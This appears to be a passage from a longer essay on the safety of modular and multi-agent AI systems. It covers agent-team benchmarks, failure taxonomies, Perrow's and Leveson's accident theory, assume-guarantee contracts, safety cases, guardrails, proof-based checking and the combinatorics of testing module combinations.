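In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents that had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centrally coordinated team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. Two other kinds of team let the agents talk to one another directly.

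The table shows how often single agents succeeded, and how much higher or lower the teams' success rates were in relative terms.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centrally coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
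| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |

Across all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Teams helped most with financial analysis, where several agents can study news, filings and operations at the same time. They did worst in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A coordinated team might have one agent look up a recipe and another check the inventory, although a single agent needed only a few steps for the whole task.

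Teams also tended to perform worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This is some evidence against patchwork AGI, since single agents keep improving. But Kim and colleagues tested one model at a time, so their main comparison did not include teams of specialists with different training.

Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate error amplification, a measure of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. It was 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centrally coordinated ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. Actual failure rates differed much less. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

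Even so, checking answers before joining them probably helps. The independent teams, which had no such check, did worse than the centrally coordinated teams on five of the six sets of tasks.

To classify what went wrong, Kim and colleagues used a taxonomy that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It has 14 types of failure in three groups, and annotators agreed closely on how to apply it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The groups are easy to illustrate with the food-crisis system:

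- Specification failures: the developers never tell the harvest agent which season to forecast.
- Misalignment between agents: the trade agent treats the forecast harvest as a recorded one.
- Verification failures: the orchestrator publishes a 40% chance of an export ban and a 70% chance of no ban without noticing the contradiction.

Tests of one agent at a time would miss the whole second group.

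### Complexity and coupling

Accident researchers studied such failures long before language models existed. In 1984, Charles Perrow classified technologies by their interactive complexity and coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect or cannot see. It is tightly coupled when each step quickly leads to the next, with little time to intervene and few substitutes for a part that fails. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that the structure of systems like nuclear plants makes some accidents inevitable in the long run, and he called these accidents "normal".

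A forecasting system could fall into any of the four categories, depending on what it forecasts and how people use it.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Analysts review a harvest forecast every month | The same forecast automatically triggers insurance payments |
| **Complex interactions** | Analysts review linked forecasts of prices and export bans every week | A program uses the same forecasts to trade grain all day |

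Some advocates of modular AI argue that it reduces complexity and coupling. Developers can test and replace each part separately, which makes the system easier to understand. They can also put delays and checks between modules, load a module only when a question needs it, and reset it afterwards. These measures give an error or a harmful plan less time to spread.

The argument is stronger for coupling than for complexity. People have time to check every intermediate result in a monthly food forecast, but not in a self-driving car about to hit someone, however modular its software is. Complexity remains a problem because droughts and export bans are still connected when separate modules forecast them, and developers also have to manage units, timing and routing.

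Extra safety parts can add complexity too. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had installed as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, not of any component by itself. She distinguishes it from reliability, which only means that a part does what its specification requires. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs jolted as they unfolded, sensors registered this as a landing, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both met their specifications, but the software's specification did not mention the jolt.

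On this view, nobody can say whether the harvest module is safe without knowing how people will use it. An error of ten percentage points may not matter in a research paper, but it could leave a province without food if an aid agency uses the forecast to decide where to store grain.

Leveson's method therefore starts with the harm the system must prevent and works back to the parts. Analysts ask how each important action could cause that harm, for example if it is missing, wrong or badly timed. An accurate famine warning is useless if it arrives too late to ship food, so the harvest module needs a deadline, which accuracy tests would not reveal.

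### Contracts between modules

Developers can still learn something about the whole system from its parts if they record the conditions under which each part works. An assume-guarantee contract states what a module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its output if the assumption holds. Two modules fit together if the first one's guarantee satisfies the second one's assumption.

Suppose the weather module guarantees that its probability of a dry season, d, is within 5 percentage points of the true value for October to March. The harvest module assumes exactly this and calculates

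P(failed harvest) = d × a + (1 − d) × b,

where a is the chance of failure in a dry season and b is the chance in any other season. The true values are 90% and 5%, and the module guarantees that its estimates of both are within 3 points. The error in the final probability is then at most

0.05 × (0.90 − 0.05) + 0.03 = 0.0725,

or about 7 points. Developers get this bound without testing the two modules together. If the weather module covered April to September instead, the contracts would not match, and developers would find the mistake before running the system.

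Contracts are consistent with Spera's theorem because they treat a module as safe only under a stated condition. The contract for the clinic records could assume that no connected module holds names together with dates of birth. The list of aid recipients would violate this assumption, so the two modules would fail the check.

In *Trust by design*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to a company's refund department, which they divide into six modules. One module records each claim, another assigns it to an authorised member of staff, and others replace that person if necessary, decide the claim and inform the customer. From a short property of each module, they derive a property of the whole department: every claim ends in approval or rejection.

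The example also shows how easily a final result can leave out an assumption. The module that assigns claims needs an available member of staff who is authorised to handle the article, and staff may not handle their own claims. If the only authorised person is also the customer, nobody can decide the claim. The conclusion about the whole department omits the condition that someone eligible must be available.

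Contracts are harder to use with learned models because developers usually have to estimate the guarantees from tests. If ten guarantees each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten hold could be as low as 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50%. To be 95% confident in all of them, developers may need 99.5% confidence in each. A guarantee can also stop holding when conditions change, for example if the climate becomes drier than in any of the test years.

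Feedback loops need extra care because each module's assumption depends on the other's guarantee. Developers can solve this by proving that if both errors are within the limit this week, both will be within it next week. For the earlier pair of modules that amplified each other's errors, this proof fails at the first step, because errors of 1 can become errors of 1.1.

### Safety cases, guardrails and proofs

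A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence and explicit reasoning to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose reusable templates for such arguments. In one of their patterns, for tasks with no known right answers, developers can argue that the AI adds no more risk than the system it replaces. An AI system that forecasts food crises could be compared with the analysts who make the forecasts now.

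Developers can also reuse the safety case for a module, but only if the new system uses the module under conditions like those in which it was tested. Evidence that a weather module is calibrated could support both a food-crisis system and a flood-warning system. However, good forecasts of seasonal rain in farming districts do not show that the module can predict an afternoon storm over a city.

Another option is a guardrail, a separate part that checks what the system is about to do and can stop it. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot's guardrails should be separate from its main model, so that engineers can verify and update them independently, and that the main model should have no way to bypass them. They propose one gate that screens the robot's plans and another that enforces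 physical limits on its movements. A robot needs both, since a collision filter cannot recognise that handing someone a knife might be dangerous, and a language model may be too slow to prevent a collision. The paper does not measure how many accidents such guardrails would prevent.

As with combined forecasts, separate guardrails help most when they make different mistakes, so a second copy of the same language model adds little. Guardrails also have to stay switched on. The car that Uber was testing had built-in emergency braking, but it was switched off.

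Franco and Gershenson prove that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without also blocking some that behave differently. Developers can choose to block too much, for example by letting a module return only a probability.

Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched in 2024, set out to replace some tests with proofs. Under its original plan, experts and AI systems would write mathematical models of different parts of the world in a shared language and join them into one. People would then specify what must not happen. Before an AI system could act, it would have to supply a proof that, according to the joined model, the chance of the forbidden result was below a set limit. A much simpler program would check the proof.

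This approach doesn't require predicting what every possible AI system will do, because the checker can reject anything that comes without a proof. It will also reject some safe plans, but that is often acceptable.

The greater difficulty is that the proof depends on the model of the world being accurate. If a proof limits the chance of disaster to 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the model leaves out something important, the real chance of disaster could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. Joining the models also brings back the problem of joint forecasts, because someone still has to specify how often droughts and export bans coincide.

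### How many combinations need testing

Without proofs, developers have to rely on tests of the joined system, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of modules. Ten modules can form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 groups of three. Including single modules, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups of all sizes. If each group took a day to test, the pairs and groups of three would take 165 days, and all 1,023 would take nearly three years. With 20 modules, there would be more than a million groups.

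In Spera's model, adding a capability never takes anything away from a system. If all ten modules are safe together, every smaller group is safe too, so a single check of all ten would be enough. In real systems, however, a smaller group may be unsafe because it lacks the guardrail that made the full system safe, or because a router calls the harvest module but leaves out the weather module it depends on. Developers therefore need to test at least the groups that can occur when a module fails or the router skips it.

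They can reduce the number by limiting which modules exchange data. If ten modules form a chain and each passes results only to the next, there are only nine connections and 55 groups of neighbouring modules, counting single modules and the whole chain. But modules that exchange no data can still interact through people who use both, as with the clinic records and the list of aid recipients.

The count also covers only one version of each module. Each module belongs to 9 of the 45 pairs, 36 of the 120 triples and 512 of the 1,023 groups, so replacing one can invalidate about half of the earlier tests, even if the new version is better.

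Suppose the old weather module forecasts 40 mm too little rain, and the harvest module has learned to add 40 mm. When the true figure is 350 mm, the weather module forecasts 310 mm, the harvest module corrects this to 350 mm, and the system predicts a failed harvest because the crop needs 370 mm. Developers then install a weather module without the error. It correctly forecasts 350 mm, but the harvest module still adds 40 mm, making 390 mm, and predicts a normal harvest. Both weather modules could satisfy a contract that allowed errors of up to 50 mm, so checking them against it would not reveal the problem.

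Developers do not always choose when to make such a change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on language models owned by other companies, and that the application's owner may have no control over updates. A safety case for the old version may not apply to the new one. Where the provider allows it, developers can keep using the old version while they run the new one on the same questions and compare both the module's output and the final forecasts. They need to repeat the tests only for the new module and those that depend on its results, directly or indirectly. If the new module is part of a loop, that includes every module in the loop.
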